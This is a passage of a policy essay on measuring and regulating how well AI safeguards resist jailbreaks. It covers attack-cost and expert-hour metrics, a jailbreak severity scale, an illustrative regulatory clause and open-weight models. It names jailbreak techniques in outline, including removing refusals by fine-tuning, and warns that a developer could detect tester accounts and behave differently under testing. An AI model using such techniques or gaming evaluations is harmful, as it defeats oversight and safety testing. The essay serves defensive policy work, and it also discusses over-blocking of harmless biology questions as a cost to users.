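A developer can improve its score by blocking the combinations FAR.AI used, since FAR.AI offers the unredacted report to frontier developers. This is partly the point of the exercise, because those combinations use techniques that real attackers share. But if developers train their classifiers on the same list every year, the scores will improve faster than the safeguards. FAR.AI plans to revise the list, which should help but will make scores from different years harder to compare.

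### Success rates and blocked users

Some testers report a percentage instead of a price. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026.

Few attackers stop after one attempt, so the risk is higher than these two small figures suggest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 12 tries on Gemini 4 Neon and after about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether either number is acceptable depends on how soon the developer would notice the attack, which the test doesn't measure.

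Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the test harder to game. It takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, which keeps them fairly recent. Because the questions are private, outsiders have to trust Gray Swan about what they are.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, measures a "resilience gap", the difference between a model's safety in normal use and its safety under attack. On its own, this measure can make an unsafe model look good. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests normally and 20% under attack, while another gives them to 60% normally and 65% under attack. The second model's gap is only 5 percentage points, compared with 19 for the first, because it was already unsafe in normal use.

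None of these measures counts the harmless requests a model blocks, so a developer could get a perfect score with a model that refuses everything, like the manufacturer of the welded steel box. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to correct this. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, using four public tests and a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common attacks.

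This is an improvement, but developers can train on public tests, and results against common attacks are weak evidence of how a safeguard will handle uncommon ones. A score that combines the two goals can also let success at one make up for failure at the other. The packaging rules avoid this by setting separate pass marks for children and adults, and China's chatbot rules similarly set separate pass marks for forbidden and permitted questions.

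### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute reports how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to break the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the newer model's.

The institute's testers needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and hours to days for Fable 5 in June, depending on the task. These were different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

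The number of hours testers needed to break a safeguard is more informative than the hours of failed attack that developers tend to announce. If good testers break a safeguard in seven hours, then seven hours can be enough. People with no background in machine learning can also understand this figure.

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's testing work, reports that its testers have broken every system they have tried. Doing so takes increasing effort, which he attributes to dedicated engineering by developers. More capable models aren't automatically harder to break, because Davies reports that capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. If so, a developer can't expect its safeguards to improve merely because its models do, and a regulator who asks for stronger safeguards is asking for something developers can achieve by spending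 more on engineering.

Expert hours are an inconsistent measure because testers start with different amounts of knowledge. One tester may have broken three earlier models from the same company and know where to look, while another may spend the first day learning how the system works. The developer may also have told the testers how its classifiers operate, which saves them time that a criminal would have to spend.

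The time a tester takes to break a safeguard also depends on luck. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single success after seven hours is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an average time to success of anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. Under the same assumption, two equally strong models would produce a gap as large as the one between 10 minutes and seven hours about one time in 20. Real testers learn as they go, which probably makes their times less erratic. But if a rule required "at least ten expert hours" on the basis of one campaign, models would still pass or fail partly by chance.

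Repeating the test with several independent teams would solve much of this problem, but *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) points out that human red-teaming is hard to scale up because it depends on creativity and costly oversight. People also tend to miss strange-looking inputs that automated searches find. As attackers automate more of the work, a program may need only a night to break a safeguard that would take an expert a week, and the cost of running the program will matter more than the number of human hours.

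The measure would become outdated for this reason even if nobody tried to game it, which a developer could do by choosing slower testers or giving them less information. The institute's figures are more trustworthy than a company's because the institute has no product to sell, though it still depends on developers for early access.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Dollars, percentages and hours all describe how hard a safeguard is to break, but the two sides in the dispute over Fable 5 mostly disagreed about how much the break mattered. In July 2026, shortly after the government lifted its order, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

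The score combines four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

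The scale scores capability gain first. If the gain is zero, the whole jailbreak is rated 0, however broad or well known it is. By Anthropic's account, older models produced the same results that Amazon found, so the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would presumably have been rated 0. This is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic assign the scores, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

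Otherwise, the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes and converts the total into a level. People can raise this level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

The option to raise a score is necessary because adding up the separate scores can understate how serious a jailbreak is. Suppose a narrow jailbreak, known to one researcher, makes a model reveal a serious new flaw in software that every bank uses. It would score high on capability gain and low on everything else. A widely shared trick that helps beginners a little could get a higher total. Anthropic's draft gives this sort of software flaw as a reason to override the formula.

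The ban on lowering a score protects against a company arguing for a lower one after a bad result, but the company can still argue earlier about the score for each axis. Since a zero for capability gain ends the process, most arguments will probably be about that axis, much as disputes under the Delaney Clause moved to whether a substance "induces cancer".

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers take over servers remotely. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a model to do exactly the same thing today would score 0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

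The general idea of the scale comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a type of security problem will never be fully solved, people need a standard way to discuss severity so they can decide what to fix first. But the two systems treat time differently. Log4Shell received a CVSS base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the base score describes the flaw itself and separate ratings cover changing circumstances.

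CVSS also shows that a formula doesn't guarantee agreement. In a 2023 study by the computer scientist Julia Wunder and colleagues, 59 CVSS users rescored flaws they had scored before, and 68% of the users gave different severity ratings the second time. The questions in CVSS are mostly narrower than "how far does this take an attacker beyond existing tools?", so scores for jailbreaks may well vary more.

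In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The criteria closely follow Anthropic's draft, but the Forum's backing may matter more, because a company is more likely to accept a bad score on a scale that its competitors also use. However, the Forum's members are the companies whose products would receive the scores.

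Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI and has contacts at most of the large developers. Even so, he complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that laboratories dispute the severity of what he reports, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act at all. A published scale would at least let outside researchers and companies argue about the same four scores, though it wouldn't settle who makes the final decision.

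### When every model is the excuse for another

Ignoring a jailbreak that provides no capability gain makes sense for a flaw like Log4Shell. Its score falls to zero because every scanner detects it, so defenders have been able to find and fix it, and the danger has shrunk. But other tools can also catch up while the danger stays the same or grows.

Suppose two companies' models can each find a serious unrepaired flaw, but only when jailbroken. Each company says its jailbreak gives an attacker nothing that the other company's model doesn't offer, so both jailbreaks are rated 0 and neither company has to do anything. If both had fixed their safeguards, the attacker would have had neither model to use.

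Whether this can happen depends on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", and a rival's poorly defended model could fit that description. When defending Fable 5 in June, Anthropic compared it with models that gave the same answers without a jailbreak. That is a much better test, because a model that answers freely has made the information available, while a jailbreak relies on a fault the developer could still repair.

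Rival models with weak safeguards are easy to find. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, May 2026) reported that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked without any changes. Its developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Many jailbreaks of better-defended models would provide no capability gain over DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

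This matters least for the most dangerous abilities. If only one model can do something, its developer can't argue that a rival model already does it, and a jailbreak that unlocks the ability gets a high score. That changes once a competitor with weak safeguards catches up. The score then falls for every developer, even though more people can now do the dangerous thing.

One method is to compare jailbreaks with the tools that existed on a fixed date. This would keep standards from slipping, but the scores would gradually stop reflecting the real risk. With a baseline of November 2021, a jailbroken model that found Log4Shell would still count as an emergency, and a developer would have to block help that any student can get from a free scanner. The Delaney Clause had the same problem, since it kept banning substances after scientists had stopped worrying about them.

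A regulator could update the date every year or two, but somebody would have to decide which new tools to include, and each tool added would exclude some jailbreaks that had counted the year before. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this "baselining challenge" an open question and suggested that companies might agree on common practices. But those companies would all benefit from a lenient baseline, so they shouldn't be the only ones choosing it.

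Whether a relative measure pulls standards down depends on which competitor it uses for comparison. Anthropic's scale compares a model with what an attacker could get elsewhere, so the least protected model has the most influence on the result. Under FAR.AI's minimum standard, a model must withstand attacks that the best-protected models already withstand, and a company gains nothing when a rival's safeguards get worse.

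## Writing a robustness requirement that can be met and checked

The officials who wrote the test for child-resistant bottles had to decide which products it covered, how long children could try to open a bottle, and how many could succeed before it failed. Anyone writing a robustness requirement, a rule stating how much attack an AI safeguard must withstand, faces similar decisions. They also have to specify what happens after someone gets past the safeguard, because a jailbreak spreads much faster than a method for opening a bottle.

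### An illustrative clause

The numbers in this clause are invented, to illustrate how the parts fit together.

1. **Harms.** The clause covers serious help with weapons that could kill many people, or with cyberattacks on essential services. Help is serious if it takes an attacker well beyond public sources and beyond what other models provide without a jailbreak.
2. **Attacker.** The safeguards must withstand a small, skilled team with ordinary customer accounts and the best publicly available attack tools.
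3. **Effort.** The team has 16 working hours and $10,000 to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on at least half of the regulator's private test requests for any one harm.
4. **Test.** The regulator chooses ten independent teams and pays them from a fee on developers. Each team must already have broken a reference model with known weaknesses. The developer explains its safeguards to them and leaves their accounts open. They test every version on sale.
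5. **Pass mark.** The developer passes if no more than one team succeeds, and must repair whatever that team found before release. A developer that fails must change its safeguards before trying again.
6. **False positives.** From 90 days after release, the safeguards may block or divert at most 1% of everyday harmless requests, and at most 10% of harmless requests from any one profession. A separate version for verified professionals can satisfy the second limit.
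7. **Reporting and repair.** Within three days of receiving a report of a jailbreak, the developer must score its severity from 0 to 4 and send any score of 2 or more to the regulator, which can change it. The developer has 30 days to repair a 2 and seven to repair a 3. It commits no offence merely because somebody found a jailbreak.
8. **Suspension.** For a 4, or a 3 that it hasn't repaired in time, the developer must switch off the affected capability, or the whole model if it can't separate the two.
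9. **Retesting.** The teams repeat the test every six months and after any major change to the model or its safeguards.
10. **Exceptions.** Only the head of the regulator may grant one, for up to 90 days, and must publish the reasons within a week.

### What the safeguards have to withstand

Without a list of harms, every bypass would count, including one that gets a chatbot to swear. The clause also ignores help that an attacker can easily get elsewhere. Yoo (2026), a law professor, argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that AI standards should compare risks with real-world alternatives instead of with zero. Yoo quotes Australia's Productivity Commission, which gave its government much the same advice in 2024. The clause counts help as available elsewhere only if an attacker can get it without a jailbreak, so that a company can't excuse its weak safeguards by pointing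 to another company's.

If the rule didn't describe the attacker, a developer could dismiss anyone who succeeded as unrealistically skilled, and a critic could demand protection against a foreign intelligence service. Such a service might steal the model. No classifier can prevent theft, so theft needs a separate rule about the developer's security.

The amount of effort a model must withstand is the hardest part of the requirement to set. No model would pass a rule with no limit on effort, because the UK's AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tried, as Davies reports. Sixteen hours would be demanding, since the institute's testers needed only six to break GPT-5.5. The regulator should try the test on existing models before adopting it, because a rule that none of them passes would ban them all, even if that was not the intent.

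The clause limits what the teams may spend, which is simpler than requiring that a jailbreak cost at least a certain amount, because estimates of that cost depend on assumptions about the attacker. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's typical figure for breaking Grok 4.5 was $122 if the attacker first tried each technique on three requests and dropped the unpromising ones, and $925 if the attacker tested every technique in full. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but Grok would have failed a legal minimum of $500 under the first assumption and passed it under the second.

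The term "universal" also needs a definition. Anthropic and its partners are working on a standard one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The clause sets the threshold at half of all requests, lower than FAR.AI's three quarters, because an attacker whose technique fails on one request can reword the request and try again.

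### Who tests, and what counts as a pass

A developer that chose its own testers could choose slow ones. A regulator could choose slow ones by accident, so each team first has to break a model that a competent team should be able to break. The test is stricter than real life because the teams' accounts stay open, whereas a developer can normally protect its model by closing attackers' accounts.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research group GovAI, recommends judging each major version of a model separately. The same model may have different safeguards for different customers or on different platforms. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable 5 through three cloud companies as well as its own products. If the regulator tested only the best-protected version, attackers would use a less protected one.

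The pass mark allows one success because luck matters a lot with ten teams. If each team independently has the same chance of breaking a model, the chance that the model passes is:

| Chance that any one team succeeds | Passes if one success is allowed | Passes if none is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 60% |
| 10% | 74% | 35% |
| 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

If no team is allowed to succeed, a model that only one team in 20 could break would fail the test 40% of the time. But allowing one success lets through some models that are fairly easy to break. Developers could also retake the test. A model with a 15% chance of passing each time would have a 39% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Requiring developers to change the safeguards between attempts helps only if the changes are real, so the regulator should publish every attempt.

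Retesting is necessary because a passing result soon goes out of date. NIST used its proof about guardrails to argue for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, and that recommendation is reasonable even for readers who doubt the proof.

The test would be affordable. Ten teams of three people, each paid $200 an hour, would cost about $96,000, plus up to $100,000 for queries and computing. The total is a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

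### What Fable 5's biology classifier cost its users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so people who asked about a lab result or their symptoms got an answer from a weaker model. On 7 August, 59 days after launch, the company announced a new classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in its own testing. If the new classifier is correct, about six in seven of the earlier diversions were unnecessary.

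Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. As an example of work this could hinder, the company cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom. Someone doing similar work with Fable 5 today would probably keep getting the weaker model.

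Anthropic had a good reason to start strict. Its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give somebody developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find anywhere else. Starting too strict and loosening safeguards later is a less dangerous mistake than the reverse, so the illustrative cap on false positives starts only after 90 days. Anthropic would have met that deadline for everyday health questions, if the remaining diversions are rare enough, but not for virologists. It would need a version for verified professionals to meet the cap for them. It has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists less restrictive biology safeguards on several of its models.

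Tests that only count jailbreaks don't measure any of this. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, while the classifier was still blocking almost all biology, and found no universal jailbreak. Dangerous biology answers are much easier to prevent when the model gives hardly any biology answers at all. The result may well hold for the new classifier too, but confirming that would require another test.

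The GovAI report recommends publishing the number of false positives, which is a start. But Scale Labs publishes an over-refusal score beside each model's risk score and still ranks the models by risk alone. A developer that wants a better rank has no reason to reduce its false positives unless a rule requires it or its customers insist on it.

### After somebody finds a jailbreak

A developer can't repair a jailbreak if nobody reads the report. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper write that Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. They suggest that companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk can help someone who later sues.

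The three days start when the developer receives the report, because a developer that could choose when to "confirm" a jailbreak might take months. The clause punishes the developer only for failing to report or repair a jailbreak, because punishing it for having had one would give developers a reason to stop looking.

The severity scores follow Anthropic's draft scale from July, which covers only cyberattacks, so somebody would have to write an equivalent for weapons. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also complain that companies grade their own failures, and letting the regulator change a score addresses this. They propose that an independent expert hear appeals, that a company's leaders sign off whenever it overrules the expert, and that statistics be published on how often this happens.

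In June, officials "improvised" and passed on their concerns informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. A published threshold for suspension would prevent a repeat, and developers would know in advance which jailbreaks could take their products offline. Suspending one capability is also much less disruptive than suspending a whole model. Anthropic has already shown that this is possible by diverting biology questions to a less capable model, which in effect suspends the capability.

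Even a good rule will sometimes give a bad result. Hospitals might depend on a model that has just failed a retest, or a network operator might need its help during an attack. The Delaney Clause gave the FDA no open way to make an exception, so the agency looked for one in the meaning of "induce cancer". Officials who can grant exceptions openly don't need to reinterpret the law, though they may still prefer not to have the choice. Yoo cites a British Treasury complaint that regulators who fear criticism adopt rigid rules because nobody can blame them for following a rule. Publishing the reasons for each exception and limiting it to 90 days should make it harder for an official to favour a company quietly, and give outsiders something to challenge in court.

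### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose a researcher finds a trick that gets a coding model to write a program exploiting a flaw in an old photo-gallery plug-in. The trick works for no other request. The plug-in's maker fixed the flaw a year ago, and two other public models write the same program when asked directly.

Under the illustrative clause, the developer scores the jailbreak 0 because it gives an attacker nothing new, and keeps offering the model. Anthropic described the bypass that led to the June order in roughly these terms. A zero-risk rule would keep the model off the market until the developer had fixed this jailbreak and every other one like it, which may never happen.

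Under an ALARP duty, whether the developer must fix a problem depends on the repair. If the repair takes an afternoon and has no side effects, the developer must make it. The developer can refuse if the repair would also block 20,000 harmless coding requests a day and each blocked request takes five minutes of a programmer's time, because that would waste almost 1,700 hours of work a day to prevent practically no harm.

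Now suppose a different model passes its test, and three weeks later an automated tool finds a few paragraphs of text that make the model answer 80% of the regulator's biology requests. Somebody posts the text on a public forum, and beginners can use it. No other model gives comparable help. The jailbreak gets the top score on every axis, so its severity is 4.

The developer must switch off the biology capability, even though the model passed, but people can keep using the model to write code. The developer can switch biology back on after it has repaired the safeguards and the teams have tested them again. A zero-risk rule would shut down the whole model, and the developer could never show that it was entitled to bring the biology answers back.

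ALARP is less reliable here than it sounds, because the developer has to weigh a suspension against a risk that nobody can estimate. Suppose the jailbreak creates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. At $10 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to accept costs of up to $100 million a year, or about $2 million a week. If suspending the biology capability cost $5 million a week, the developer could argue for leaving it on. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be about $19 million a week and the developer would have to suspend it. A British regulator would probably insist on caution, but the developer would make the first estimate while the jailbreak was spreading.

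| Rule | Narrow jailbreak, nothing gained | Universal jailbreak for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative clause | The model stays up and the developer records the jailbreak | The developer switches off biology until a repair passes the test |
| Zero-risk rule | The developer withdraws the model | The developer withdraws the model |
| ALARP duty | The developer repairs it if the repair is cheap | Depends on an estimate that the two sides will dispute |

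The clause does better than the other two rules on these cases, but only if someone scores the jailbreaks correctly. If officials wrongly gave the second jailbreak a score of 2, the developer would have 30 days to fix it.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

A regulator that can't organise ten teams for every model could start with a cheaper option, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards that FAR.AI published with its leaderboard in July 2026. To meet it, a developer needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop certain common jailbreaks, and any versions of them that an attacker could readily discover, from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Of the standard's 67 jailbreak techniques, 23 put the harmful request inside other content, such as a story or an unfinished document, and the other 44 disguise the request or pressure the model to comply.

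This is a technology-based standard. FAR.AI built it from defences that some developers already run, so nobody has to estimate how many people a jailbreak might kill. FAR.AI recommends filtering requests and answers, and monitoring the model's reasoning or internal signals before the user sees anything. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the July test, so the standard is achievable.

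*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That seems right for a large company, though it may understate the work involved. Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced its layered defences that July, and both spent more than a year improving them. A smaller developer might have to wait that long before releasing a dangerous model, or buy its filters from someone else.

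Failing this standard is much more informative than passing it. The AI model used as a judge mistook only 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks for successes, so a developer can hardly attribute a failure to judging errors. But FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a perfect result. FAR.AI acknowledges this limit and says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

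It suggests that governments use the standard when buying AI systems or when deciding which models need closer testing. Both uses are sensible. Under the illustrative clause, a regulator could run FAR.AI's attacks first and have the human teams test only the models that withstand them. FAR.AI's standard has no cap on false positives and no deadline for repairs, so it couldn't replace the rest of the clause.

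### How to make the floor rise

FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences improve, but a law can't depend on a nonprofit's plans. The 1990 reform of the Clean Air Act tied the limits for existing plants to the cleanest 12% in each industry. That formula doesn't work with so few leading AI developers, because 12% of four is less than one. A simpler rule would add an attack to the compulsory list once two developers' models had resisted it for a year. Requiring two would prevent one company's unusual product from setting the standard for everybody.

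This would fail if the leading companies stopped improving, or if the best current practice was never good enough. Congress faced a similar problem and required the EPA to examine the risk that remained after plants had installed good equipment. For AI, the GovAI report recommends stating in advance how the requirements will strengthen as models become more useful for biological misuse. The 16 hours in the sample clause might become 32 once a model could guide a beginner through work that now takes a trained biologist.

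The clause would also become stricter without any amendment, because the teams would bring better tools every year. The Delaney Clause tightened in much the same way as chemists improved their instruments, but those instruments only revealed traces that were already in the food. Better attack tools make a model more dangerous, because criminals can use them too. If the tools improve much faster than the defences, eventually no new model will pass. The regulator would then have to say openly whether it was lowering the figure or keeping new models off the market.

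### Objections to performance rules

Developers will train their models to pass the test. This does some good if the models learn to resist a type of attack, but little if they only memorise the test. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. FAR.AI rewrites the prompts it finds online because it expects developers to have already blocked the exact wording. Human teams who invent new attacks are harder to prepare for. A regulator can also compare a model's results on public and private questions, since a large gap suggests memorising.

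Cheating is a more serious worry. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and reduce their emissions while it ran. An AI company could do the same if it knew which accounts belonged to the testers. The regulator should therefore repeat some of the successful attacks, and some of the harmless requests, from accounts the company can't link to the testers.

When the test questions are private, a company that fails can't easily show that the test was unfair. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests that public reports describe the method and give one example question with the dangerous details removed. That helps outsiders judge the test, but a company that has just failed needs more. It should get the full record of every attack that beat its safeguards, which it also needs to fix them, and the right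 to have an independent expert rescore the answers. An undeserved pass is harder to deal with, because the company won't appeal and the public can't see the evidence. The best remedy is probably to let outside experts with security clearance check a sample of the results.

Another objection, which is largely correct, is that a pass mark lets developers stop improving once they meet it. Under the illustrative clause, a developer that has passed must still repair new jailbreaks and prepare for the next test, but it can ignore a cheap improvement that nobody has demanded. British law handles this better by requiring any further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate, and the clause could add the same duty. The developer and the regulator would argue about individual precautions, as happens in Britain, but the pass mark would still apply regardless of the outcome.

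The clause offers no good solution for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests of how models behave as autonomous agents. But even a developer with excellent safeguards couldn't make its users keep them, because anybody can run the model without the classifier or remove its refusals with a little extra training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fairly modest effort may also restore dangerous knowledge that developers have tried to erase from a finished model.

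FAR.AI's methods show how useful such a model can be to someone who wants dangerous material. Its researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write harmful test requests, and had open-weight models rate the requests because commercial ones often refused. DeepSeek can't change or switch off copies that other people run, so the clause's repair deadlines and suspension power have no effect on them.

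### Where a flat ban is clearer

A requirement for open-weight models should address what the model can do after somebody has removed its safeguards. Testers can check this before release by training away the refusals and then asking for help with the listed harms. If the model gives serious help with a weapon that could kill many people, the law should forbid the developer from publishing the weights. This ban doesn't need a performance figure, because the developer can't repair a failure after release and an inspector can easily tell whether the weights are public.

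A ban also suits activities that people can do without. Nobody would want a law that let an AI system launch nuclear missiles by mistake once in a million hours, and a law against connecting the system to the missiles is shorter and easier to enforce. A ban would also suit the sale of a version without safeguards to customers the developer hasn't checked. A company can comply with these bans by not doing what they forbid. But it could break a rule against having a model that anybody can jailbreak without doing anything, if a stranger found a prompt that worked.

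Banning a whole field of questions is harder to justify. Anthropic came close to doing this with biology, and most of what it blocked was harmless by the standard it later adopted. If a large share of an activity is useful and a developer can separate out most of the dangerous part, a performance rule is worth the extra trouble.

Even a flat ban on releasing weights depends on someone finding that a model is dangerous. The Delaney Clause depended on a finding too, and because Congress set no deadline, Red No. 3 stayed in food for 35 years after the FDA banned it from cosmetics. A ban on releasing weights should specify the test and give the regulator perhaps 60 days to complete it, with no release in the meantime. It should also specify when it ends. Once people can download another model that gives the same help, banning the next one protects hardly anybody, and the regulator would do better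 to spend its time on defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.
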